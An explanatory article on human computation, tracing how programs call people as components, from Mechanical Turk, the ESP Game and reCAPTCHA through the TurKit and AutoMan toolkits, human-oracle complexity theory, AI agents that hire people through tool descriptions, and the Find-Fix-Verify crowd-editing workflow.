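# Human judgement as a component that software can call: hybrid human-machine systems and their limits

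## What it means for a program to call a person

Some computer programs pause partway through their work, send a question to a person, and use the answer to continue. For example, a program that sorts photographs but cannot reliably recognise animals might send a photograph over the internet with the question "Is there a dog in this picture?" and two buttons, yes and no. Someone presses yes and earns a few cents, and the program files the photograph under dogs and moves on to the next one. Jeff Barr and Luis Felipe Cabrera, both of Amazon, used the dog question in ACM Queue in 2006 to explain Mechanical Turk, the company's online marketplace where software gets such answers from paid strangers.

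Computer scientists call the general practice human computation, a term whose modern sense goes back to von Ahn's doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Human computation* (2005). A later survey, Quinn and Bederson's *Human Computation* (2011), quotes the thesis's definition, which refers to using human processing power on "problems that computers cannot yet solve". Quinn and Bederson find that most definitions agree on two points: the problem is of a kind that a computer might some day solve, and the system directs what the people do. The second point excludes Wikipedia, because its contributors choose for themselves which articles to write. It also excludes Google's PageRank algorithm, which uses links that people made between web pages for their own reasons, in some cases before the algorithm existed.

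Human computation differs from crowdsourcing, though many writers use the terms interchangeably. Jeff Howe, who coined "crowdsourcing" in Wired magazine, used it to mean handing a job once done by an employee to a large, undefined group through an open call. Quinn and Bederson say that crowdsourcing replaces employees with members of the public, while human computation replaces computers with people. The two overlap in a marketplace like Mechanical Turk, but either can occur alone. Law and von Ahn's textbook *Human Computation* (2011) counts a system that sends its tasks to a closed staff, hired by interview, as human computation without a crowd.

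A human call is a request that a program sends to a person for an answer or an action that it will use in its next step. The worker is the person who responds, paid or unpaid, and the requester is the person or organisation on whose behalf the program sends the request. The orchestrator is the program or AI model that selects each step and the person or software to call for it. In the example, it is the photo-sorting program. It reaches the worker through an API (application programming interface), a fixed set of commands that lets one piece of software use another. The work usually comes as microtasks, which are self-contained and take seconds or minutes, so the worker needs to know almost nothing about the larger job. On Mechanical Turk, a microtask is called a human intelligence task, or HIT.

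### The clerk and the judge

A person can serve as part of a procedure by following its rules, or by supplying something that the rules leave out.

Computing began with people who followed rules. Before tabulating machines, as Law and von Ahn recount, a computer was a person who calculated for a living. Three astronomers worked out the path of Halley's comet in 1758. A 1938 project to produce mathematical tables could employ more than 450 people with no mathematical skill because human computers often worked from a computing plan, a sheet of paper with explicit instructions for each step. Sometimes two people did the same calculation independently and a third compared the results. Alan Turing had such human computers in mind when he described the digital computer. His theoretical machine writes symbols on an unlimited tape, and a table determines which symbol comes next. A patient person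 with paper, pencil and the same table would produce the same results.

The philosopher John Searle built a well-known argument on the same figure in 1980. He imagined himself in a closed room, knowing no Chinese, with a rulebook that told him which Chinese characters to pass out in response to the characters that came in. If the rulebook was good enough, people outside would take the replies for those of a Chinese speaker, even though he understood none of them. Searle was arguing against the claim that running the right program is enough for understanding, and philosophers still disagree about whether he succeeded. The argument is relevant here because Searle gave himself a clerk's job. His own understanding plays no part in the work, and a machine that followed the same rulebook could replace him without anyone outside noticing.

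Amazon named its Mechanical Turk marketplace after a wooden chess-playing figure that Wolfgang von Kempelen built in 1769. The Turk beat many opponents, and according to Barr and Cabrera, its secret was a chess master hidden inside. Nobody could give him a rulebook for winning at chess, so he relied on his own skill. He was a judge, in the sense of someone who supplies an answer for which nobody has written the rule. Workers who recognize a dog in a photograph, pick the best-looking of several pictures, or say whether a story sounds plausible are also judges. Programs today mostly call people as judges, because they can do a clerk's work of following written rules themselves.

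The word "computation" does not quite fit human judgement. Law and von Ahn define it as turning an input into an output by an explicit, finite set of instructions, and they count a person tagging an image as performing a basic unit of it. But the tagger's instructions are only to look at the image and type a word, with no rules for getting from one to the other. The explicit rules are in the program around her, which determines what she sees, what she may answer and what happens to the answer.

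Quinn and Bederson use a narrower definition of computation, at least where taste is concerned. They say that PicBreeder, a site where users evolve graphical patterns by choosing among computer-generated ones, is probably not computation because the choices are subjective. Amazon did not exclude subjective choices. One of its early internal tasks asked people to choose the best of several street photographs to represent a business. A program can handle both calls in the same way, but they differ when someone wants to know whether the answer was right.

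Real jobs can mix the two roles. LiveOps, a company that Quinn and Bederson mention, had online workers follow a script to answer telephone calls for businesses. The job was designed as a clerk's, but callers who were upset or hard to follow presumably needed more than the script contained.

Machines can also learn to do a judge's work. Law and von Ahn report that the winning program in a 2010 competition to sort 200,000 photographs into 1,000 categories got 71.8 per cent right. Software now routinely recognises dogs in photographs. Engineers achieved this without writing down a rule for dogs, by training models on very large numbers of human answers. That competition alone supplied 1.2 million training images, and several Mechanical Turk workers had checked each one. Software can replace a clerk because the rule for the work exists, and it can replace a judge once enough of her past answers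 exist, even if nobody has written down the rule behind them.

### From labelling games to Mechanical Turk

People labelled images for fun in the ESP Game, which von Ahn and Dabbish described in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004). The game paired strangers at random over the internet and showed both the same image. The partners could not communicate, and each typed guesses at what the other was typing. When both had entered the same word, they scored points and moved on to the next image, trying to agree on as many images as they could in two and a half minutes. Players were not asked to describe the image, but it was the only thing they had in common, so the easiest word to agree on was one that described it. The program kept the agreed word as a label and made it taboo when the image appeared again, which pushed players from words like "man" or "picture" towards more specific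 ones.

Between 9 August and 10 December 2003, 13,630 people played the game and produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images. A pair produced 3.89 labels a minute on average. Von Ahn and Dabbish calculated that at this rate, 5,000 people playing around the clock would need 31 days to put one label on each of the 425 million images Google then indexed. To check the quality, they showed 15 people 20 of the images, each with its first six labels. On average, the raters would have used about five of the six to describe the picture to someone who could not see it, and they found almost no labels unrelated to the picture. The test was small and used only images that already had more than five labels, so pictures on which players seldom agreed were unlikely to be included. Google nonetheless adopted the game to improve its image search.

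Players of a second game, Peekaboom, showed where in the picture the dog was. One player uncovered parts of an image until the other guessed the word, and the parts uncovered over many rounds marked out the object. Nearly 30,000 people played it within a year of its release in August 2005, according to von Ahn's *Games with a Purpose* (2006).

Amazon came to the idea while trying to remove duplicate products from its site. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Mechanical Turk Revisited*, tens of thousands of duplicates were turning up around the turn of the millennium, and the engineers who tried to write software for the job gave up. A manager, Venky Harinarayan, proposed dividing the site into small sections, such as a hundred product pages for can openers, and sending each section to a person over the internet. The patent on this scheme, *Hybrid machine/human computing arrangement*, dates to filings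 in 2001, two years before the ESP Game went online, but the US patent office did not grant it until March 2007.

The patent describes a computer some of whose components happen to be people. It works in this order:

1. A task server splits the job into subtasks that anyone can do without training, such as deciding whether two photographs show the same person.
2. The requesting program states through an API what kind of thing will go in (text or speech, for instance) and what kind of thing must come out (text, numbers, or tuples, which are ordered groups of values). It also states the accuracy it needs, the longest time it will allow and what it will pay.
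3. A coordinating server looks up which registered people suit the subtask and sends it to several of them.
4. The same server compares the replies and passes one result back.

The patent proposes a power rating for the whole arrangement, analogous to a processor's clock speed. It also allows some nodes to be ordinary computers that perform the same subtask and reply over the same network. The program that sent the request would not need to identify which kind of node had replied.

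Amazon opened Mechanical Turk to outside customers in November 2005. The launch notice, Amazon Web Services' *Announcing Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2005), presented the service as reversing the roles people usually assume, with a program making the request and a person returning the result. The following year, Barr and Cabrera wrote that to the application the transaction "looks very much like any remote procedure call", the usual way for a program to run a routine on another machine and get the result back as if the routine were its own.

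Calling a person involved more steps than calling ordinary software. The requester deposited the workers' pay in advance, plus 10 per cent for Amazon, and the application loaded its tasks onto the site. Workers browsed the site, accepted tasks that interested them and submitted answers. The application checked at intervals for finished work. It approved acceptable work, which released the payment, and copied the answers into its own records.

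### When an AI model does the calling

In all these systems, a programmer had decided beforehand when the program would call on a person. Rough Type, a technology blog, described the arrangement when Amazon received its patent. The programmer writes a task that is hard for a computer into the program, and when the program reaches that point, it posts the task and gets a person's input back. The program made the request, but a person had already chosen when to make it, how to word it and which answers to allow.

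An AI agent takes over some of those choices. It is an AI model that plans a series of steps and carries them out with tools, such as a search engine, a calendar or a program that runs code. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic published in late 2024. A service that follows MCP gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a statement of the input it takes. The model picks a tool, fills in the input and receives the result. The format doesn't require the tool to be software, so a tool that returns a photograph of a shop front may be a person with a phone. By 2026 the marketplace RentAHuman was offering people for agents to hire, and a research framework named Human Tool treated the person as one more tool on the model's list.

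When a language model is the orchestrator, it decides as it works whether to ask a person, whom to ask, and how to word the question, which nobody needs to have foreseen. It can also use a wider range of answers. Older programs could handle only the replies their programmers had provided for, so Mechanical Turk's forms used radio buttons, check boxes, drop-down menus and text fields. A language model can take in a rambling paragraph, even one saying that the question makes no sense, and revise its plan, though the revision may not be sensible.

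### A three-part test

Talk of "humans in the loop" covers almost any arrangement in which a person and a computer have something to do with each other. Three conditions pick out a human call:

- The program starts the exchange.
- The program or its designer has fixed the form of the answer before the worker sees the question.
- The answer returns to the program, which uses it in what it does next.

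Amazon never stated the test in these words, but the first and last conditions are close to its launch notice, and the middle one matches the output types in its patent. "Form" here means the kind of output the program expects, such as a yes or no, a word or a photograph, but not which word or photograph. An agent that can read free text needs very little fixed in advance, so the condition on form is the most likely to weaken.

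reCAPTCHA passes, and it is probably the human call that most people have answered. Websites had long used CAPTCHAs, distorted images of text, to keep out automated programs. Von Ahn's version, which Big Think dates to 2007, showed visitors a word from an old book or newspaper that text-recognition software had failed to read, and what they typed went into the transcription. Each word went to about five users on average, von Ahn told readers of a question-and-answer page, PBS's *Luis von Ahn*, with some words needing only two or three and others about ten. One could object that the visitor started the exchange, since she came to the site to open an e-mail account. But the program picked the word, put it in front of her and took the result away. She may never have learned that a book was involved. The test looks only at the direction of the exchange, and whether the worker knew or agreed is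 a separate question.

VizWiz, a phone application for blind people, is a borderline case. A user might photograph two restroom doors and ask which is the men's, and a few workers on Mechanical Turk reply. This closely resembles the dog example, but Quinn and Bederson class it as an exchange from requester to worker, because the computer only carries the question and takes no active part in solving the problem. On a strict reading, it fails the first condition, and it also fails the last because the answer is for the user.

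Some workers rate a language model's outputs so that its developer can train it further. Typically, a program shows them two replies, they mark the better one, and the training process uses their choice. The training software therefore calls people many times, but the finished model calls nobody when it answers a member of the public. Active learning is the clearest case of a program calling a person, because the software itself picks the unlabelled examples it would learn most from and has people label only those. When a research team orders a million labels in one batch, a program starts the exchange only in the weak sense that it hands out the work.

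When a doctor types symptoms into diagnostic software, she starts the exchange and uses the answer, so the software is her tool and is not calling her. If the same software reads scans, sets aside the ones it cannot classify and waits for her reading before it issues its report, then it is calling her. She is now the worker, even though her office and screen are the same, because the software requests her reading and uses it.

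A supervisor who can stop a system also fails the test, in his case because the program sends him no request. He watches and acts when he sees fit. If the program pauses before a payment and sends him a request to approve or refuse it, that is a human call. An organisation may well describe both arrangements as human oversight, but a supervisor who only answers requests for approval cannot object to a step for which the program sends none.

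When an employee answers a manager's question, no program has called a person, because a person both asks the question and receives the answer. The work may be the same either way, since a shop assistant can tell a manager or an inventory program that a shelf is empty. But the manager can also respond to a shrug, a question in return, or a remark that the trouble is in the warehouse, whereas if the program provides two buttons, the assistant can only press one of them.

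## How a call to a person differs from a call to software

In a program's text, a call to a person can look the same as a call to software. *TurKit* (Little, Chilton and colleagues, 2010) describes a toolkit for writing programs that call Mechanical Turk workers. One of its sample programs collects five suggestions of things to see in New York and ranks them with JavaScript's ordinary sort command. A single line, which puts the question "Which is better?" to a vote, shows that workers make the comparisons.

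A call to a person may resemble a call to software in the code, but it behaves differently when the program runs. Programmers expect a function, a piece of software that takes an input and returns a result, to have fixed types of input and output, the same answer each time, a known delay, no memory between calls, interchangeable copies and clear errors. A person meets none of these six expectations, though plenty of software also fails to meet one or another of them.

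### Where a person departs from the contract

A web form can limit a worker to two answers, just as a function can be limited to returning true or false, but it can't make her look at the picture she is asked to judge. It is less clear whether a fixed format can capture what she actually judged. *AutoMan* (Barowy, Curtsinger, Berger and colleagues, 2012) describes a system for using paid human answers in ordinary programs. Because some workers submit a form without touching it, the system ticks some checkboxes at random beforehand so that untouched forms seldom agree with one another. A worker who wants to leave a text answer blank must type "NA". The input must also be in a form that a person can understand. *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (Yampolskiy, 2012) notes that a person can't understand a video stored as a binary string until a computer plays it.

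A function that adds two and three returns five every time it runs, so a programmer can test it once and trust it afterwards. But two workers may answer the same question differently even when both are careful. When AutoMan sent workers the question "How many spoiled apples are in this image?", their answers split almost evenly between two numbers because they disagreed about what counts as spoiled.

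Delay varies even more than the answers do. For tasks that paid one cent, Little and colleagues waited four minutes on average for a first answer. The fastest came in seven seconds, and 82 per cent took between 30 seconds and five minutes. An AutoMan program that asked workers which of several objects did not belong usually finished in minutes, but took several hours when it ran late in the evening, US time. Most of the workers lived in the United States or India, so the delay depended partly on who was awake.

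A person remembers earlier calls, whereas a simple function keeps nothing from one call to the next. If software does have a memory, the programmer put it there and can clear it. A worker who has just rated ten photographs may well judge the eleventh against them, and asking her a question she has already answered adds little. AutoMan sometimes reposts a question at higher pay, and Mechanical Turk treats the repost as a new task open to everyone, so AutoMan disqualifies workers who have already answered that question.

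Two copies of a routine on two servers are interchangeable, and a marketplace encourages requesters to think of workers the same way. Mechanical Turk's main measure of a worker is the share of her past answers that requesters accepted. Barowy and colleagues point out that a high acceptance rate for transcribing audio is no evidence that she can translate Chinese. Workers who pick only easy tasks may also have better records than more capable workers who attempt hard ones.

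Errors are also harder to diagnose when the call is to a person. A failing function normally returns a message that identifies the fault, or at least shows that there was one. If nobody takes a task, the pay may have been too low or the time too short, and AutoMan cannot determine which. A wrong answer is worse because it has the same form as a right one.

Workers also do things that a function's contract doesn't cover. They can refuse a task, because posting a question on Mechanical Turk only makes an offer. They can also negotiate, though the marketplace gave them little room for it. A worker could leave a task alone in the hope of better pay, and some of AutoMan's workers wrote to its developers to defend their answers or apologise for misunderstanding a question, but a program that reads only the answer field receives none of this.

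A person's hundredth answer may be worse than her first because she is tired, or better because she has worked out what the requester wants. The requester can't tell which has happened just from seeing that her answers have changed.

Finally, a worker, unlike software, has an interest in the outcome. If she is paid per answer, she gains by spending little effort on each. She also has a record to protect, because many requesters require an acceptance rate of about 90 per cent. A worker who wrote one of two competing paragraphs has a reason to vote for her own, so TurKit lets a programmer bar workers from voting on text they wrote.

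### TurKit: buying each answer once

A TurKit program might wait for answers from hundreds of people over several days, and in that time the computer may restart or the programmer may find a mistake. A restart erases the intermediate results that a program normally keeps in working memory, and starting again from the top would mean paying for every answer again. The programmer could save the program's exact position in a database after each step, but this makes even a simple program awkward to write.

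Little and colleagues noticed that only a few steps in such a program are expensive. Repeating the computer's own work costs almost nothing. Their method, which they call crash-and-rerun, therefore restarts the whole program from its first line every time and stores only the results that would be costly or impossible to reproduce. The programmer marks those steps with the word *once*. In the following pseudocode, adapted to the dog photographs, *get_answer* stops the program if no worker has replied yet:

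```
photo    = once( pick_at_random(all_photos) )
task_1   = once( post("Is there a dog in this picture?", photo) )
answer_1 = once( get_answer(task_1) )

if answer_1 == "yes":
    task_2   = once( post("What is the dog doing?", photo) )
    answer_2 = once( get_answer(task_2) )
    file_under_dogs(photo, answer_2)
```

Suppose that the program runs three times, with a power cut during the second run.

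| Run | Already in the store | What happens | Added to the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The program picks photograph 17 and posts the first question as task 501. Nobody has replied, so it stops. | Photograph 17, task 501 |
| 2 | Photograph 17, task 501 | A worker has pressed yes. The program posts the second question as task 502, and then the computer loses power. | "Yes", task 502 |
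| 3 | Photograph 17, task 501, "yes", task 502 | A worker has typed "sleeping". The program files the photograph and finishes. | "Sleeping" |

The program started three times, but the requester bought only two answers. TurKit handles the missing reply in the first run and the power cut in the second in the same way, by restarting the program later. This is why a program can stop instead of waiting. Without the store, the second run would have picked another photograph, posted a new first question and stopped again because it had no reply. Every later run would have done the same, so the requester would have kept paying for answers that the program never used.

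The random choice on the first line needs *once*, just as the paid questions do. TurKit stores results in a list and matches them to the marked steps by order, so the program must reach those steps in the same order on every run. Users did not find this obvious. The developers eventually changed JavaScript's random-number command to produce the same numbers on each rerun. TurKit also checks whether the marked steps still match the list, but it misses some changes. For example, if a programmer swaps two lines that each draw a random number, each line receives the other's stored value without warning.

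The method has a small flaw because TurKit records a step only after it has succeeded. If the power fails after Mechanical Turk has accepted a question but before TurKit has stored the task number, the next run will post the question again.

Crash-and-rerun wastes computing time to save money and human effort, and the measurements support this trade-off. Little and colleagues examined 20 programs that had bought 29,731 answers for $364.85, a little over a cent each. The largest had posted 956 tasks, and replaying all of them took 10.6 seconds, less than the wait for 99 per cent of the one-cent tasks. The method would fail for a program that never ends, because the list would grow until each replay took longer than waiting for a person.

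The store also let a programmer run the first half of a program, look at the answers and then write the second half. Another researcher could use the program and its store to replay the whole experiment without hiring anyone.

TurKit stores a worker's answer and reuses it instead of asking again, so a call returns the same result every time, as programmers expect of a function. A careless answer is therefore kept permanently too.

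### AutoMan: naming a confidence level and a budget

In TurKit, the programmer had to choose the pay, the time limit and the number of workers. Barowy and colleagues designed AutoMan to set these automatically. The programmer writes the question and its possible answers, sets a budget, and can specify a confidence level (the default is 95 per cent). The program then calls the question like any other function.

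AutoMan sets the number of workers according to how likely they are to agree by accident. If a question has *k* possible answers and *n* workers choose at random, the chance that they all choose the same one is *k* × (1/*k*)ⁿ. The system starts with the smallest *n* that makes this chance 5 per cent or less. A yes-or-no question needs six workers in agreement, since five would agree by accident about 6 per cent of the time. A question with five options needs three. A seven-digit number needs only two, because two people typing at random would almost never enter the same one. If the workers disagree, AutoMan calculates how many more answers it is likely to need, posts those tasks and tests again. Each new test is another opportunity for accidental agreement, so the system requires stronger agreement in later rounds.

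When nobody takes a task before its deadline, AutoMan multiplies both the reward and the time allowed by the same factor, *g*, because either may have been too small. A large *g* finds an acceptable wage quickly but gives workers a reason to wait for the reward to rise. If the reward starts at *R* and each task has probability *p* of remaining untaken until the next round, someone who waits *i* rounds can expect (*pg*)ⁱ × *R*, because the reward grows by a factor of *g* each round but somebody else may take the task first. Waiting therefore gains nothing on average as long as *g* is no more than 1/*p*. Within that limit, the system can double the reward if half of all tasks remain untaken until the next round, but can raise it by only a quarter if four-fifths do. AutoMan estimates *p* from the share of earlier offers that nobody accepted.

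If the budget cannot cover the next round, AutoMan stops before posting it. The programmer can then add money or accept the answer at a lower confidence than she asked for, but she has to write the code for the second case herself. This turns one kind of human failure into a clear error familiar to programmers. AutoMan also stores every response, so a program that crashes does not lose the responses it has paid for.

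In one test, AutoMan had workers read number plates from 72 photographs classed as extremely difficult, and ran the set twice. The workers got 91.6 per cent right at an average of about 12 cents a plate, and half the plates took less than two minutes.

A 95 per cent confidence level means that workers answering at random would have produced such strong agreement at most one time in 20, not that the result has a 95 per cent chance of being correct. Barowy and colleagues say the method assumes that workers answer independently and that none does worse than random guessing. They argue that someone who knows the right answer has no financial reason to give a wrong one, which is plausible for number plates.

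As far as anyone can tell, the spoiled-apples task met both assumptions, but it still caused trouble. AutoMan kept buying answers until one number was far enough ahead to rule out chance. Barowy and colleagues count this as correct behaviour, and by the system's own definition it was. But people disagreed because the wording was ambiguous, and asking more of them could show only which reading of "spoiled" was more common. A colleague would probably have asked what "spoiled" meant.

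### Paying people to wait

Most of the delay in a marketplace comes from waiting for someone to notice and accept a task. AutoMan can shorten this wait by posting more tasks than it expects to need and cancelling the rest once it has enough answers. The programmer controls how many extra tasks it posts by stating what her time is worth. The odd-one-out program took between one and three hours at the default value, which is the minimum wage. Two runs with the value set to $50 finished in 68 and 168 seconds. However, workers may complete all the extra tasks before the system can cancel them, and the requester then has to pay for every one.

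An interactive program needs an answer sooner than workers can be recruited on demand. In *Crowds in Two Seconds* (2011), Michael Bernstein and colleagues proposed recruiting them beforehand. Their retainer model pays workers a small wage to stand by, and they can do other things while they wait. When a question arrives, an alert calls them back to the page. The method assembled a crowd in about two seconds. One application was a camera that recorded a short video and had the waiting crowd pick the best moment as a photograph.

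Paying workers to stand by removes the time spent finding one, though the worker still needs time to look and think. The requester pays a standby worker even for an hour when no question comes, whereas a marketplace task costs nothing until someone completes it. Standby pay therefore suits programs that call often or cannot wait. It also brings back part of ordinary employment, in which an employer pays people to be available.

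### The person as an oracle

While engineers were building these repairs, theorists asked how much work a problem takes if a program may consult a person. They already had a tool for such questions, called an oracle, which is an imaginary part of a computer that answers any question of a certain type in a single step, without showing how. Theorists use oracles to compare problems, by supposing that an oracle can solve one problem and calculating how much work another would then require.

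Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, replace the oracle with a person. Their human-assisted Turing machine follows its table of rules, but it can also send a question to a person and continue with the answer. They measure the work in a computation as a pair of quantities, one for the person and one for the machine, and do not add them together.

The model needs an exact statement of what the person can do. Theorists represent a yes-or-no problem as a set of strings, which they call a language. All the image files that show a dog form one such set, since every file is a string of symbols. To decide the language is to say, for any file, whether it belongs to the set. Yampolskiy lists four versions of Shahaf and Amir's human oracle:

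- In the simplest, a person is a collection of languages, each of which she can decide in constant time, meaning a time that does not grow with the length of the question.
- A second version pairs each language with a function that gives her time as the question gets longer.
- A third pairs each language with a probability *p* that her answer is right.
- A fourth pairs it with a utility function, to capture the better work that people do when they are paid.

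A conversation shows why calls, text sent and human work should be counted separately. Suppose that a machine has to pass for human over *n* sentences by sending each one to a person for a reply. If the person remembers the conversation, the machine makes *n* calls and sends *n* sentences. If she does not, or if a different worker answers each time, the machine must send the whole history with every call. It then sends 1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 sentences, or 210 for a conversation of 20. The number of calls is still 20, but if reading takes time, the human work also grows with the square of the conversation's length. Shahaf and Amir treat these cases separately, and the difference between them is the extra reading required when workers are treated as interchangeable.

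Keeping two totals also corrects computer science's habit of counting a comparison between two items as one quick step. Quicksort, a standard sorting method, needs about 650 comparisons on average to put 100 items in order, which a computer finishes in far less than a second. If the items are photographs and people must say which of two looks better, with three one-cent votes on each pair, the same method costs about $19.50 and may take days. A programmer who saw the human total separately would look for a method with fewer comparisons, even if the machine had to do much more work.

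Researchers had long used the term "AI-complete" informally for problems they believed only a machine as intelligent as a person could solve. Under Yampolskiy's formal definition, a problem is AI-complete if people can solve it and a computer can convert every other problem that people can solve into it with a manageable amount of work. Crouser, Hescott and Chang (2014) had a more practical purpose. In *Toward complexity measures for systems involving human computation*, they used what they called the Human Oracle Model to compare how much human effort several well-known systems require.

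Yampolskiy's model is precise because it leaves out much of what TurKit and AutoMan had to handle. The version with a time function makes delay depend on the length of the question, but AutoMan's long delays depended on the hour of the day, regardless of the question's length. The version with a probability uses one value of *p* for a whole class of questions, so it can't represent a worker who is tired or has improved with practice. Yampolskiy also assumes that people cooperate, "perhaps because of a reward", so his oracle never refuses.

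He also defines an idealised oracle that can do whatever any human mind can do. It can translate Chinese, for example, because some people can. A real program has to find such a person, check that she is as good as she claims, and depend on her being available. Neither total includes any of this.

The model also assumes that a question defines a "language", meaning a set that every string either belongs to or does not. Files that show a dog come close to forming such a set, but pictures of three spoiled apples do not form one until someone has decided what "spoiled" means. For a question like "Which is better?", there may be no set apart from people's answers, and then an oracle's probability of being right has no meaning.

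More recent theory has moved towards oracles whose answers vary. *Computing with Stochastic Oracles in AI-Augmented Computation* (Wang, 2026) describes a Turing machine whose oracle draws each response from a range, with probabilities that depend on the context. One of the paper's two arrangements uses cached, or stored, responses, much like TurKit's list. Wang's oracles represent AI systems, not people. But a language model, like a person, can give different answers to the same question, so programmers who use such models already work without one of the six guarantees and are used to checking and repeating calls. In this respect, a person is a less unusual component now than in 2010, although a person, unlike a model, may still hold out for better pay.

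### Human Tool: describing a person to an AI agent

AutoMan's programmer wrote the question and decided where in the program it belonged. An AI agent acting as the orchestrator needs some description of the person before it can do either. In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose a format for this description, modelled on the way the Model Context Protocol describes software to an agent. They start from how people differ from software, writing that people are nondeterministic, vary in how long they take, have cognitive limits, and may refuse or negotiate.

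The person's profile has three parts. *Capabilities* are things she can do that remain hard for AI, such as making a subtle judgement, having an original idea or acting in the physical world. *Information* is what she knows and the agent does not, including her expertise, private circumstances and preferences. *Authority* covers which decisions need her approval and what the agent may be told about her. For someone planning a holiday, the profile might record that she can telephone a hotel, that she hates early flights, and that nobody may spend her money without asking her.

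A software tool's description comes from its developer, who can test it. In this system, people described themselves in a questionnaire the day before, and the program placed the resulting profile in the model's prompt. The agent's information about a person is therefore only as accurate as that person's self-assessment.

Once it has the profile, the agent divides the job into smaller and smaller steps and considers at each one whether the person or the AI should act. It calls the person under three conditions, which match the parts of the profile:

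- The step needs an ability in which she has the advantage.
- It depends on information that the agent cannot get elsewhere.
- It requires somebody to take responsibility or give permission, for reasons of safety, privacy or ethics.

In the travel planner that Tang and colleagues built, the agent called on the traveller to state her preferences, weigh cost against comfort, and choose among itineraries that satisfied all the rules. It handled the rest of the plan itself.

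The exchange has four stages. The agent first explains the goal and how it and the person will work together. During the work it asks questions, offers prompts or guidance, and may criticise an idea to draw out a better one. If something goes wrong, it explains the misunderstanding, corrects the error and restores a shared understanding of the task. At the end it confirms the result. Tang and colleagues also say the agent should sound natural and encouraging, be open about its limits and avoid repeating itself.

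If a traveller replies that the question is a poor one, the stage for errors gives the agent a way to respond. The stages are less help when someone declines to answer or never replies. That problem hardly arose in the experiment, where 32 people worked with the system in supervised 15-minute sessions. An agent that hired strangers would still need a way to survive long waits, which TurKit supplied, and a rule for setting pay, which AutoMan supplied.

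The people in the experiment also differed from Mechanical Turk workers because they were answering calls about their own work, planning a trip or a story with the agent's help. This explains why the description could include authority. A traveller can approve a payment because the money is hers, but a stranger hired to compare two hotels can only give a judgement.

Tang and colleagues anticipate the objection that their framework's name degrades people. "Tool", they write, denotes "a coordination abstraction, not a reduction of human authority or responsibility". In their account, the agent manages the sequence of steps, while the person makes the decisions that matter and remains the one whose satisfaction counts. The design partly supports this, because the agent can call a person solely because a step requires human authority, even if the AI could do the step perfectly well. But some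 participants said they felt "carried along" by the agent's guidance, and Tang and colleagues suggest adding checkpoints to give people more control.

Where the limits of authority are kept also matters. The profile may state that the traveller must approve every payment, but the model receives that rule as text and has to infer which steps it covers. It might not classify a refundable hotel reservation that needs a card number as a payment. A stricter design would put the rule in the payment software, which could reject any charge that lacked the traveller's approval.

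## Splitting a task into questions for different people, and where that fails

A stranger can say whether a photograph shows a dog without knowing what the answer is for, but nobody on a microtask marketplace will edit a whole essay or build a website for a few cents. A requester who wants such work from a crowd has to split it into smaller questions that different people can answer separately, which researchers call decomposition. The workflow is the order of the human and machine steps, and how each step's result feeds into the next.

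Splitting a task into questions for different people works only if each person can answer their part well without seeing the whole. Vote counting meets this condition because the people counting in one ward need no information from the next, but a detective novel does not, since whoever writes chapter nine has to know which clues are in chapter three. Most jobs fall between these two, and workflows vary widely in how much of the whole each worker can see.

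### Soylent: finding, fixing and checking

*Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) describes an add-in for Microsoft Word that sends a writer's text to Mechanical Turk workers for shortening or proofreading. The researchers had learned to expect poor results from about 30 per cent of open-ended tasks. Some workers did as little as possible. One was given a paragraph full of mistakes to proofread and corrected a single character. Others tried too hard, like the worker who was asked to reword a phrase and supplied ten synonyms in a row.

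Their remedy, Find-Fix-Verify, gives three parts of the job to three groups of people. Suppose that a writer wants to shorten this (invented) paragraph:

> The committee met on Tuesday in order to discuss the budget. It is important to note that the budget had risen by a tenth.

1. **Find.** Ten workers each mark text that could be shorter. Six mark "in order to", four mark "It is important to note that", and one marks "on Tuesday". The program keeps any passage that at least a fifth of the workers marked, so it leaves "on Tuesday" alone.
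2. **Fix.** For each remaining passage, five workers suggest a shorter version and say whether it could go altogether. They can read the whole paragraph but can change only the highlighted words.
3. **Verify.** Five new workers look at all the suggestions and flag any that contain a language mistake or change the meaning. The program discards a suggestion if a majority object to it.

The program now has several acceptable versions of each passage. The writer moves a slider to choose a length, and the program picks the combination that fits.

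Having different workers find and fix problems costs more than having one worker do both, but it prevents a lazy worker from always choosing the easiest problem. Once the program has selected a passage, it can assign a hard problem to that worker. Separate stages also make it clear which suggestions are alternatives for fixing the same problem. This would be harder to work out if five people had each edited the whole paragraph. People who suggested a version may not vote on the suggestions.

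The last stage relies on checking being easier than writing. In the proofreading test, 28 of the workers' 62 suggested corrections were ungrammatical, yet the versions that won the vote fixed 29 of the 33 errors that workers had found. Checking helped less when the task was to shorten text. Of 126 suggestions, 37 were ungrammatical. The checkers caught 19 of these but also rejected 15 good suggestions, which reduced the ungrammatical share from 29 per cent to about 20.

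Shortening a paragraph cost $1.41 on average. Workers typically took 18.5 minutes in total to accept the tasks and just under two minutes to do them. They cut the five test texts to between 78 and 90 per cent of their original length.

Some of the remaining errors came from dividing the task. In the example, workers might vote to delete "It is important to note that", which would leave a sentence beginning with a lowercase "the". Bernstein and colleagues often saw this kind of mistake, because workers who voted for a deletion could not fix the text around it. In a stranger case, a technical text had two matching phrases, each a description followed by a name in brackets. The program sent the phrases to different workers, who could see the whole paragraph but not each other's edits. One cut the name and kept the description, and the other did the reverse. Either cut would have been fine alone,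 but together they made the phrases inconsistent.

### Building on earlier answers, or starting afresh

One obvious fix is to show each worker what the others have done. *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes* (Little, Chilton and colleagues, 2010) tested this on three kinds of task. It compared an iterative process, in which workers saw earlier answers and could build on them, with a parallel one, in which each worker started from scratch.

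For the first task, Little and colleagues used 30 images. Six workers in each version described each image, and votes between the descriptions decided which was best. The iterative workers saw the best description so far. The second task used six invented companies, and for each company, six workers suggested five names each. The third used twelve passages, each so blurred that some words were illegible on their own, and sixteen workers tried to read each passage.

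| Task | Building on earlier answers | Starting afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Describing an image (average rating out of 10) | 7.9 | 7.4 |
| Naming a company (average rating out of 10) | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Reading blurred text (words correct) | 65% | 62% |

Seeing earlier work raised the average each time, although the difference for blurred text could easily have arisen by chance. For images, seeing earlier work seems to have helped mainly by making the descriptions longer (about 336 characters against 241). The advantage disappeared once Little and colleagues allowed for length.

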